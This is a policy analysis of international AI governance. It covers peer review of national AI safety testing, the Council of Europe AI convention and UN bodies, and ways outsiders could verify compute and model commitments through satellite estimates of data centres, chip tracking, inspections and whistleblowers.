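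Developers grant this access voluntarily. *Google, Microsoft and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* (Tom's Hardware, May 2026) reported that these three companies had joined OpenAI and Anthropic in giving the American institute early access, and that the institute had completed more than 40 assessments. *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that AISI has no legal power to make companies share models.

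Two events in September 2026 showed how easily Britain could lose access to American AI models. Anthropic released its Mythos 5.1 model without giving it to AISI, and told the institute that no organisation outside the United States had it. Later that month the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold their newest models from AISI until American authorities had tested them. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* reports that a British official confirmed the request. In Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*, an American official explained that "they're American companies".

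The US government relented in October after British lobbying, and AISI began testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, was confident that the testing would continue but warned that a country relying on foreign technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* in The Indian Express.

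A foreign institute can test a model only if it can run it. Unless the model's weights are public, this requires the consent of the developer and, in practice, of the developer's government. This would be a serious weakness in a peer review. FATF, by contrast, can review a country that does not cooperate.

Tests also go out of date quickly. In December 2026 AISI published results for two OpenAI models on a simulated company network that had taken five months to design, build and secure. GPT-6.2 Astra broke through it in just over five hours, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). The network had no human defenders, and the models ran without their usual safeguards. Once a model has solved a test completely, governments cannot use that test to tell whether the next model is more dangerous. They need a new one, and they cannot directly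 compare its scores with those from the old test.

### A treaty, a questionnaire and a conference

The Council of Europe's convention on AI comes closest to giving governments a duty to explain themselves to one another. It is a binding treaty on human rights, democracy and the rule of law, open to countries outside Europe. Each party must report to a conference of the parties within two years of joining, and periodically after that, on what it has done about AI used by public authorities and private companies. The conference decides the format of the reports and can recommend how to apply the treaty.

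The treaty provides for no visits, ratings or penalties. But because the conference sets its own procedure, the parties could agree to question one another about their reports, as parties to the Convention on Nuclear Safety do. Such a review would still miss much of what matters for frontier AI. The treaty does not cover national defence, lets parties leave out activities that protect national security, and exempts most research on systems that are not yet in use. Each state also chooses whether to apply the treaty's obligations to private companies or to deal with them through "other appropriate measures".

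By 15 June 2026 the convention had 21 signatories, according to the Council of Europe (2026). The EU ratified it in May 2026. The convention takes effect about three months after five signatories have ratified it, including at least three Council of Europe member states. The EU does not count towards those three. Under these rules the EU could not have become a party before 1 September 2026, so its first report will not be due before September 2028.

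UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, offers states a readiness assessment based on its 2021 recommendation on the ethics of AI. A government completes a long questionnaire, with UNESCO's help, on the country's laws, society, economy, education and research, and technical infrastructure. The result is usually a public report with recommendations, which can help a ministry that has never listed its own gaps. But no other government cross-examines the state, and the questionnaire measures how prepared a country is, not whether it has kept a promise about frontier models.

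In 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel presented its report on 6 July 2026, at the start of the first Dialogue in Geneva. According to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*, delegations from 163 countries attended over two days and discussed subjects such as unequal access to computing power and the protection of children.

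Neither the panel nor the Dialogue reviews what states do. The panel's 40 experts summarise research on AI, and the Dialogue's mandate, quoted in Digital Watch's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance inaugural meeting*, is to "share best practices and lessons learned". The panel could still help reviewers, who would need a neutral account of what a dangerous capability is. The second Dialogue will take place in New York in May 2027.

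### Certifying countries instead of companies

Robert Trager, Ben Harack, Anka Reuel and colleagues made the fullest proposal in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023). They suggest an International AI Organization that would certify countries, not companies or individual models. Its design borrows from FATF and the UN agencies for civil aviation and shipping.

Under this scheme, states first agree on minimum standards for overseeing civilian AI. Each country writes these standards into its own law and supervises its own developers, for example through licences. An international body then examines whether the country's rules and regulator meet the standards, and certifies the country if they do. Certified countries refuse to import goods made using AI from uncertified countries, and can also refuse to sell them specialised chips and other inputs. A country might have to adopt both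 bans to be certified.

If the international body examined the regulator, it would not need to see a company's weights or code. It could read the law, count the regulator's technical staff and ask for examples of enforcement. But reviewers might rely too much on what the law says, as the IAEA's team did in Japan in 2007.

The trade bans are harder to apply. A customs officer can tell where a car comes from, but not whether its designers used a model from an uncertified country. Companies use AI in so much of their work that a strict ban would soon cover most of a country's exports. A narrow ban would be easy to avoid by moving the last stage of production elsewhere.

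The greatest difficulty is that some country would have to refuse trade with a leading AI power. Suppose a medium-sized country buys $20 billion of affected American goods and services a year, and replacing them would cost 10% more. The ban would cost it $2 billion a year, while the whole world would share any gain in safety. Unlike a bank that drops customers in a grey-listed country, the importer would pay to enforce a rule on everyone's behalf. It could also expect American retaliation, so each country would prefer the others to go first.

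Washington is also unlikely to apply for a certificate. In September 2026, Trump dismissed worldwide regulation of AI as a "globalist scheme", according to Business Standard. Even Britain, a close ally with the best-funded testing institute, could not be sure of seeing American models that month. The EU has a better chance, because its market is large and its AI Act already applies to foreign developers that sell there. But its own companies would lose the leading American models, and American firms design most of the chips that a rival European developer would need.

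The proposal looks more practical if the United States and China both join at the start. The threat would then apply mainly to countries that host data centres or smaller developers, and few of these could do without chips from certified suppliers. Certification could stop developers from moving to a country with lax rules, but it would do much less to make the two largest AI powers keep their promises, just as FATF has never put a G7 country on its grey list.

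### What one review would contain

Governments could start with a peer review without trade penalties. Suppose a country with several large developers has promised that independent experts will test every new frontier model for dangerous hacking abilities before release, and that developers will report serious incidents within 15 days. The review might proceed as follows.

| Step | Contents |
|---|---|
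| National report | Every frontier model released that year, with the dates of its tests and release and the name of the tester; each incident and how long the developer took to report it; fines and other enforcement |
| Questions | Models or incidents that appear in public sources but not in the report; complaints from governments whose networks an agent has entered |
| Sample tests | A few models drawn at random, which the country's own institute and a foreign one test with the same code |
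| Published findings | The reviewers' conclusions, the country's reply, and recommendations with deadlines |

The reviewers' questions would reveal some omissions. If the national report lists 11 tested models but developers announced 14, the reviewers can ask about the other three by name. They could not do this for models that a company uses only internally, unless the law requires the company to declare them.

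Sample tests would show whether the original results were sound. Suppose the country has released 14 models and the safety tests of three of them were badly flawed. If the reviewers draw two models at random, they have a 40% chance of including at least one of the three. If they draw five, the chance rises to 77%. If the country chooses the sample, it can avoid all three. The two institutes would have to agree in advance on the instructions, the number of attempts and an acceptable margin to avoid disputes over gaps like those in the 2024 exercise.

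The reviewers could publish their methods and conclusions while keeping the most hazardous questions secret. Canada's institute recommends a similar "selective disclosure" for tests that involve weapons or hacking. Non-sensitive results may also get a public directory. Seven companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, signed a text in Paris on 9 November 2026 that supports such a directory and independent assessments. The French presidency's announcement included no timetable or penalties, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026).

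The review should cover only civilian AI, at least at first. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) left out defence and national security because governments often don't publish those rules, so outsiders can't tell whether a rule is unpublished or doesn't exist. Reviewers would face the same problem. If the review used FATF's voting rule, a country would find it hard to soften the findings on civilian AI.

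### Few experts, two countries and many rivals

Few governments employ people who can test a frontier model, but one AI review would not need many more reviewers than the five or six on a FATF team. A small state might have nothing to contribute, although smaller institutes did contribute to the joint exercises. Kenya wrote ten fraud tasks and translated the test into Kiswahili, which a larger institute without native speakers could not have done well. A handful of countries would still have to do the heavier technical work, and they may tire of it. A common fund to pay independent testers would spread the burden.

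A harder objection is that the largest developers are in the United States and China, so reviews of everyone else would miss most of the risk. Other countries do have developers to review, such as Mistral in France and Cohere in Canada, and they have good reason to question the United States and China. Countries without reactors take part in the nuclear safety reviews because fallout crosses borders, and Australia has already had an American company's agent inside a government portal. But these countries may not get answers, since the United States has missed its human rights review twice and China is outside the network of institutes.

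Reviewers would also be rivals. NIST, which houses the American institute, states in *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) that the institute will use the network to "advocate for U.S. interests" and to counter authoritarian influence. Coe and Vaynman's dilemma about openness applies here too, because a Chinese tester who learned how an American model's safeguards work would also learn how to get around them, as would an American testing a Chinese model.

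Rival governments could read each other's national reports and ask questions, while leaving the testing to an institute that both accept. They may be the most useful readers, as in human rights reviews, where sensitive questions come mainly from adversaries. Their criticism would be partisan, but if they asked about a model missing from a report, the question would still have a factual answer.

The United States and China could also begin with less sensitive work. Bessent expects them to compare testing methods in their AI dialogue, and they could do this by repeating the 2024 exercise in which institutes tested a publicly downloadable model on schoolchildren's maths problems. Neither side would reveal a secret, and each would find out whether it could reproduce a score the other had reported.

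## Which AI commitments can be checked from outside

American and Chinese officials could both test a model that anyone can download, but many AI commitments concern buildings they are not allowed to enter and models they are not allowed to run. Outsiders can learn much more about some of these commitments than others. Satellites can photograph the cooling equipment that a 300-megawatt data centre needs, but they cannot show whether a company has given its own staff an untested model.

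| Commitment | Independent evidence | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Limit or declare the number and size of data centres | Satellite and heat images, building permits, power use | Small or disguised sites; who uses the computers |
| Limit or declare chip stocks | Sales figures, trade and payment records | Smuggled or resold chips; where each chip is now |
| Avoid or declare training runs above a limit | Size and power use of known sites; staff who talk | Whether the chips train models or serve users; runs split between sites |
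| Report dangerous-capability tests honestly | Repeat tests, if outsiders can run the model | Results the developer left out; abilities behind the safeguards |
| Keep safeguards on released models | Public testing by anyone with an account | Failures nobody has found; versions for selected customers |
| Restrict internal use of unreleased models | Whistleblowers, leaks, damage outside the company | Almost everything else |

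Wasil and colleagues list five methods that need little or no access: images from above, monitoring of electricity use, customs data, financial records and whistleblowers. Each can fill gaps in the others. For example, a site that satellites miss still needs electricity and chips, so electricity monitoring or purchase records may reveal it. Wasil and colleagues call these methods a valuable starting point, but concede that they are weak at detecting violations in software or violations that someone is determined to hide.

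### Estimating a data centre's size from its fans

The research group Epoch AI tracks large AI data centres from public information. According to its *Methodology*, researchers learn of sites from news reports, company announcements and satellite images. They then look for large cooling units, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation, a combination that warehouses and factories lack. Local permits for diesel generators often show how much backup power the owner expects to need, and heat images from drones help show when a site starts running.

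Cooling is the most useful clue, because the electricity that chips use turns into heat. The researchers count the cooling units, measure their fans and compare them with hundreds of commercial products. They then calculate

power of computing equipment = capacity of each cooling unit × number of units ÷ an allowance for other heat

At one Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres wide, and estimated a total cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. A permit gave almost the same figure. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, Epoch AI mistook another type of cooler for cooling towers and estimated 1,500 MW, far too much for a building of that size. It expects 80% of its power estimates to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so when it estimates 300 MW, the true value is usually between 215 and 420 MW.

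Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* reported that the database covered about 15% of the world's AI computing power when it opened, with 13 American sites. By 3 December 2026, Epoch AI put the database's coverage at 46%, with a likely range of 30–79%. The database now includes sites in China. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* page uses satellite images and company statements, among other sources, to estimate that a data centre in Inner Mongolia has 170 MW of computing equipment.

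Governments have better satellites and presumably know more, but they seldom publish what they see. Public estimates let smaller states and journalists challenge a false declaration. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, reviewed 24 tools that the IAEA uses to assess nuclear programmes to see which would work for AI. Krawec rated a public database of open sources as highly feasible because it needs nobody's permission, voluntary reports from developers as moderately feasible, and full hardware inventories as hard to achieve because a central authority would have to demand them. But few people can yet repeat Epoch AI's work. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that Epoch AI does not explain in detail how to analyse the images, and that the firm SemiAnalysis sells its estimates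 privately.

### What 200,000 chips could do

Suppose outsiders estimate that a site draws about 300 MW and therefore holds roughly 200,000 chips. Each chip can perform 10^15 operations a second, but a real training run achieves only part of that speed, say 40%. A run of 5×10^26 operations, about 50 times the size of those behind the strongest systems of 2024, would take

5×10^26 ÷ (200,000 × 10^15 × 0.4) = 6.25 million seconds, or about 72 days

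The example resembles a real site. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* page lists 237 MW of computing equipment for the whole Omaha complex, with computing power equal to about 199,000 H100s. The H100 is an Nvidia chip that researchers use as a standard for comparing other chips.

The calculation puts an upper limit on what the site could have done. If it opened a month ago, it can't have finished such a run, and at this rate it could finish about five a year. But the same chips can also answer users' questions, and a busy site looks much the same from outside either way. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, doubt that power use alone could distinguish training from other work if a state was trying to deceive observers. Epoch AI often can't tell who is using a site, and it labels its guess that Google DeepMind uses the Omaha site "speculative".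 ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* makes a similar point about American knowledge of China, and calls for rules requiring sellers of computing power to identify their customers.

If the estimate is 10% too low, outsiders have missed 20,000 chips, which would need about two years to complete the same run on their own. An error of that size seems tolerable, but Epoch AI's margin of error is wider than 10%. If the true figure is 1.4 times the estimate, outsiders have missed 80,000 chips, which could finish the run in about six months.

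Power is also a poor guide to computing capacity unless outsiders know which chips a site uses. Epoch AI estimates that a megawatt of equipment in Omaha provides as much computing as about 840 H100s, while a megawatt at the Huawei site provides as much as about 480. The Omaha figure should reach almost 2,300 by the third quarter of 2028, as newer chips arrive. A chip's speed also depends on the precision of the arithmetic. Epoch AI believes most of the largest training runs use 8-bit numbers, at which an H100 performs nearly 2×10^15 operations a second. At that speed, the run in the example would take about 37 days instead of 72.

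### Better algorithms and smaller sites

A limit that is safe today may not be safe in two years. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that better training methods cut the computing needed for a given level of ability to about a third each year. At that rate, a model that takes 5×10^26 operations to train now would take about 5.6×10^25 in two years. The 20,000 missing chips could then train it in 80 days.

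Chips also do about 1.6 times more work per unit of electricity each year. If both trends continued, and the state could get new chips, a project that needs 300 MW today would need about 13 MW in two years. These rates are past averages that may not last, and a single invention can exceed them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed by a factor of about seven.

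Better algorithms matter less if governments only want to know which country is ahead. The countries with the most chips can use those algorithms too. The largest sites therefore remain a reasonable guide to which country can build the most capable models, but a much poorer guide to whether a smaller project has passed a fixed level of danger.

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) estimate that satellites can reliably find data centres above about 10 MW, or 10,000 H100s. In the test behind this figure, a computer program recognised every data centre above that size and missed all four smaller ones. A site with 10,000 chips usually needs cooling towers or large water-cooled plants, which look odd on a small building. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of coolers as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container.

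The 10 MW figure comes from one public study, and intelligence agencies may find smaller sites. But the study did not test sites that anyone was trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten think a state could conceivably hide 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though the upper end would be difficult. Electricity records could help, but outsiders usually need the power company's cooperation to get them. Cryptocurrency mines and some factories also use steady power day and night, so they can look like data centers in these records.

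A state could also split a training run between several sites. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 20 data centres with 5,000 H100s each. Each would draw about 6 MW, as much as 5,500 American homes, and be too small for satellites to detect reliably. At the speed in the earlier example, the 20 sites together could complete the run of 5×10^26 operations in about 145 days, or about six months if the distance between them made the run 30% longer. Engineers have trained large models across several data centres, though nobody has publicly shown that 20 small ones could match a single large one at this scale.

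Scattering the chips gives the cheat more chances of being discovered, because every site needs builders, technicians and deliveries. If each of the 20 sites had an independent 10% chance of discovery, the chance that at least one was discovered would be 88% (1 − 0.9^20). That site would give other governments something specific to ask about, though it would not prove that the other 19 existed.

### Following the chips

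Scher and Thiergart conclude that verification should concentrate on chips rather than data centres. Most data centres have nothing to do with AI, and some hold classified government systems that no state wants to discuss. Advanced chips depend on very few companies. Koopmanschap and Barten note that one firm makes the most advanced machines for printing chips, three make the fast memory that AI chips need, and one, TSMC in Taiwan, produces almost all the most advanced logic chips.

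This makes it possible to estimate world production quite well, but tracing every chip is much harder. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of an estimated 20.2 million AI chips to the company that owns them. Of the remaining 4.5 million, it attributes about 1.1 million to China without naming the owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace many of the rest and leave around a million unaccounted for. If all of those were as fast as the chips in the example and belonged to one secret project, the project could finish the run in about two weeks. They almost certainly belong to many owners, most with nothing to hide, but public records can't prove this.

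Atmospheric scientists could measure the CFC-11 from all the illegal factories at once because the gas mixed in the air. Secret computing leaves no such worldwide trace, so outsiders have to find the chips or the sites one by one. Knowing who owns a chip isn't enough to locate it, because owners can move or resell chips.

### Judging a model without the developer's help

If a developer keeps a model on its own computers, outsiders without special access can test only the version it offers to the public. If that version refuses to help with a biological weapon, outsiders learn something about the safeguards but very little about what the model could do without them. A developer that reported weak dangerous abilities may have told the truth or just have good safeguards.

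Government testers with special access must also make sure they receive the right model. A state could submit a weaker version or change the model after the test. Scher and Thiergart suggest running the test inside protected hardware that can confirm the tested model is the one in use, without showing the model to the testers. They doubt that existing chips could resist a well-funded government. Even a test of the right model may miss a dangerous ability, because AI capabilities were still outpacing evaluators in 2026, according to MIRI's *Summary* of their work.

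Safeguards on released models are much easier to test, since independent researchers can try to get around them. One harmful answer disproves a claim that the model always refuses, but proving that a safeguard works is harder. If testers make 1,000 independent attempts and all fail, they can be about 95% confident that such attempts succeed less than 0.3% of the time. But if users made 100,000 similar attempts a day, up to 300 could still succeed, and a skilled attacker, who would not choose attempts at random, could succeed more often. The developer can also change the safeguards at any time, and testers would then have to start again.

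Developers' internal use of their own models leaves the least evidence. A developer may use an unreleased model to write software or to design its successor, and electricity records will not show which. Outsiders may find out when something goes wrong outside the company, as happened when agents entered an Australian government portal, but otherwise they depend on people inside the company for information.

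Insiders can be very effective when the law protects and rewards them. Wasil and colleagues mention the American programme for reporting financial misconduct, which pays informants 10–30% of the penalties their evidence brings in. In 2016 three people revealed that the bank Merrill Lynch had misused up to $58 billion a day of customers' money. The bank paid $415 million to settle, and the informants received $83 million. But they were reporting a company to a government that wanted the information. An engineer who tells a foreign power about a secret state project risks prosecution as a spy, and the state can limit the number of staff and monitor their contacts. Regular interviews with staff would help, but the state would have to allow them.

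Promises to keep weapons under human control raise similar problems. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, proposed ways to find out whether AI in a drone could control the use of force, but these methods depend on inspectors who can examine the drone's software or chips.

### Four answers on how much access is enough

Wasil and colleagues start with methods that need no access, and would add inspections and reporting by the chips themselves where governments agree to them. They argue that each method would cover gaps in the others. They expect outside observation to detect large AI facilities and unusual flows of equipment, but consider inspections stronger evidence.

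*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) also combines methods, but gives satellite images and public information only a supporting role. Its six layers of verification are security features inside chips, devices that record traffic between chips, sensors that measure power and similar signals, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. A state would have to show that its declared work followed the rules and that it had no large-scale undeclared computing. Satellite images can help find hidden sites, but can't show whether declared work followed the rules.

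Baker and colleagues intend each layer to provide evidence largely independent of the others. If three independent methods would each catch a violation half the time, at least one would catch it 87.5% of the time. The benefit is smaller if the same precaution defeats several methods. For example, keeping the staff small and loyal might defeat whistleblowing, interviews and foreign intelligence. The layers based on people could start soon, while those based on hardware need research and testing before states could rely on them to catch a determined cheat.

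Harack, Trager and colleagues are more optimistic in *Verification for International AI Governance*. They find that states could verify many AI agreements today, some of them with existing hardware. Those agreements include pooling resources for a joint project and, where the sender accepts the risk of misuse, sharing knowledge or chips. They say states can't yet verify rules on what data centres compute, but could after five years of serious effort. They think outsiders can learn the broad scale of a rival's computing and catch some false declarations, but can't reliably follow individual computations.

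One proposal for data centres would let a state prove that it followed the rules without revealing its secrets to a rival. Equipment at the data centre would record a short code derived from the data and programs it used. The state would later send the originals in encrypted form to a separate data centre that both sides had built and secured together. Computers there would check the originals against the codes, run the agreed tests and release only the result. Two governments could operate this without an international body, but each would still have to let the other examine and monitor its equipment.

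Scher and Thiergart hold that states need some access to each other's data centres to enforce ambitious limits, and that physical inspections can often replace technology that does not exist yet. The strictest proposal, a draft treaty that Scher, Abecassis and colleagues published in November 2025, would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Anyone with more computing power than 16 H100s in one place would have to keep the chips in a monitored facility, where inspectors would at first have continuous physical access.

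Scher and colleagues reject voluntary declarations of chips as insufficient because the US and Chinese governments would each suspect the other of hiding some. They also doubt that chips could report on themselves reliably from unknown locations, since an owner could refuse to install the necessary software. They would also restrict some AI research and check compliance through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence gathering.

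### Why they disagree

The groups disagree largely because they want to catch projects of different sizes. At the chip speed assumed earlier, the time needed for a run varies greatly with the limit.

| Chips at one site | Run of 5×10^26 operations | Run of 10^24 operations |
|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 72 days | 3.5 hours |
| 10,000 | 4 years | 3 days |
| 1,000 | 40 years | 29 days |
| 16 | 2,500 years | 5 years |

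If only training runs of at least 5×10^26 FLOP are dangerous, a site small enough to escape satellites would need about four years or more to complete one, though better algorithms would shorten this. If a run of 10^24 FLOP is dangerous, the draft treaty is right that outside observation is not enough, because a hidden site could finish one in days or weeks. Nobody knows which limit is closer to the truth. Scher and colleagues deliberately chose a low limit because they think setting it too high would be disastrous, but they acknowledge that it would ban runs smaller than those behind some models people already use safely.

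The groups also assume different gains from cheating. Scher and colleagues fear that an AI far more capable than humans could cause human extinction, and that a state that controlled one might gain unrivalled power. Under the deterrence condition, no later penalty could outweigh that gain, so other states would have to stop the project before it succeeded. Baker and colleagues also consider more modest rules, such as testing a powerful model before wide release. A state that broke such a rule might gain a few months' lead, and a good chance of exposure could deter it.

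In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) considers an agreement between the United States and China to announce large training runs in advance and let the other side monitor them, without limiting what either may build. This could appeal to both countries if neither expected a short lead to last, but it would appeal much less to a country that thought it was about to win permanently. Timing also matters, because governments that discover an undeclared run after the state responsible has copied the finished model learn about the run but get no advance warning.

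Rivals also differ in how much openness they would accept, and technical work can't settle that difference. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to verify a ban on all nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. According to Daley, both numbers came from political judgements about how much uncertainty each government would accept, not from seismology. For AI, Daley describes a circle in which a state restricts access because it fears spying, its rival still has doubts and demands more access, and those demands increase the fear of spying. Better analysis can make this worse, because software that detects a forbidden run may also infer a laboratory's working methods from the same records.

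Harack and colleagues propose a neutral data centre, which would reduce the conflict between transparency and security if it worked as they hope. Daley accepts that such methods can limit leaks in small tests, but regards it as conjecture that they would work against a hostile state. Koopmanschap and Barten, like most of the technical literature, leave out political and commercial obstacles, so their estimates describe what governments could do if they agreed to cooperate.

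Governments can make their AI facilities easier to observe from outside without letting anyone in. They could publish a list of their large data centres and the power each one uses, and promise not to interfere with satellites that watch them. Harack and colleagues also recommend keeping AI facilities away from advanced military equipment, so that any visits allowed later would expose fewer secrets. Scher and colleagues, who think their proposed treaty has no political support yet, would start with confidence-building and transparency measures and add the stricter controls later.

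Governments could test the stricter methods in the meantime. An international group of scientists spent two decades developing and testing ideas that were later used in the monitoring system for the nuclear test ban. Daley proposes much shorter rounds for AI, in which developers, chip makers and government agencies would find out what each method can detect and what information it reveals.
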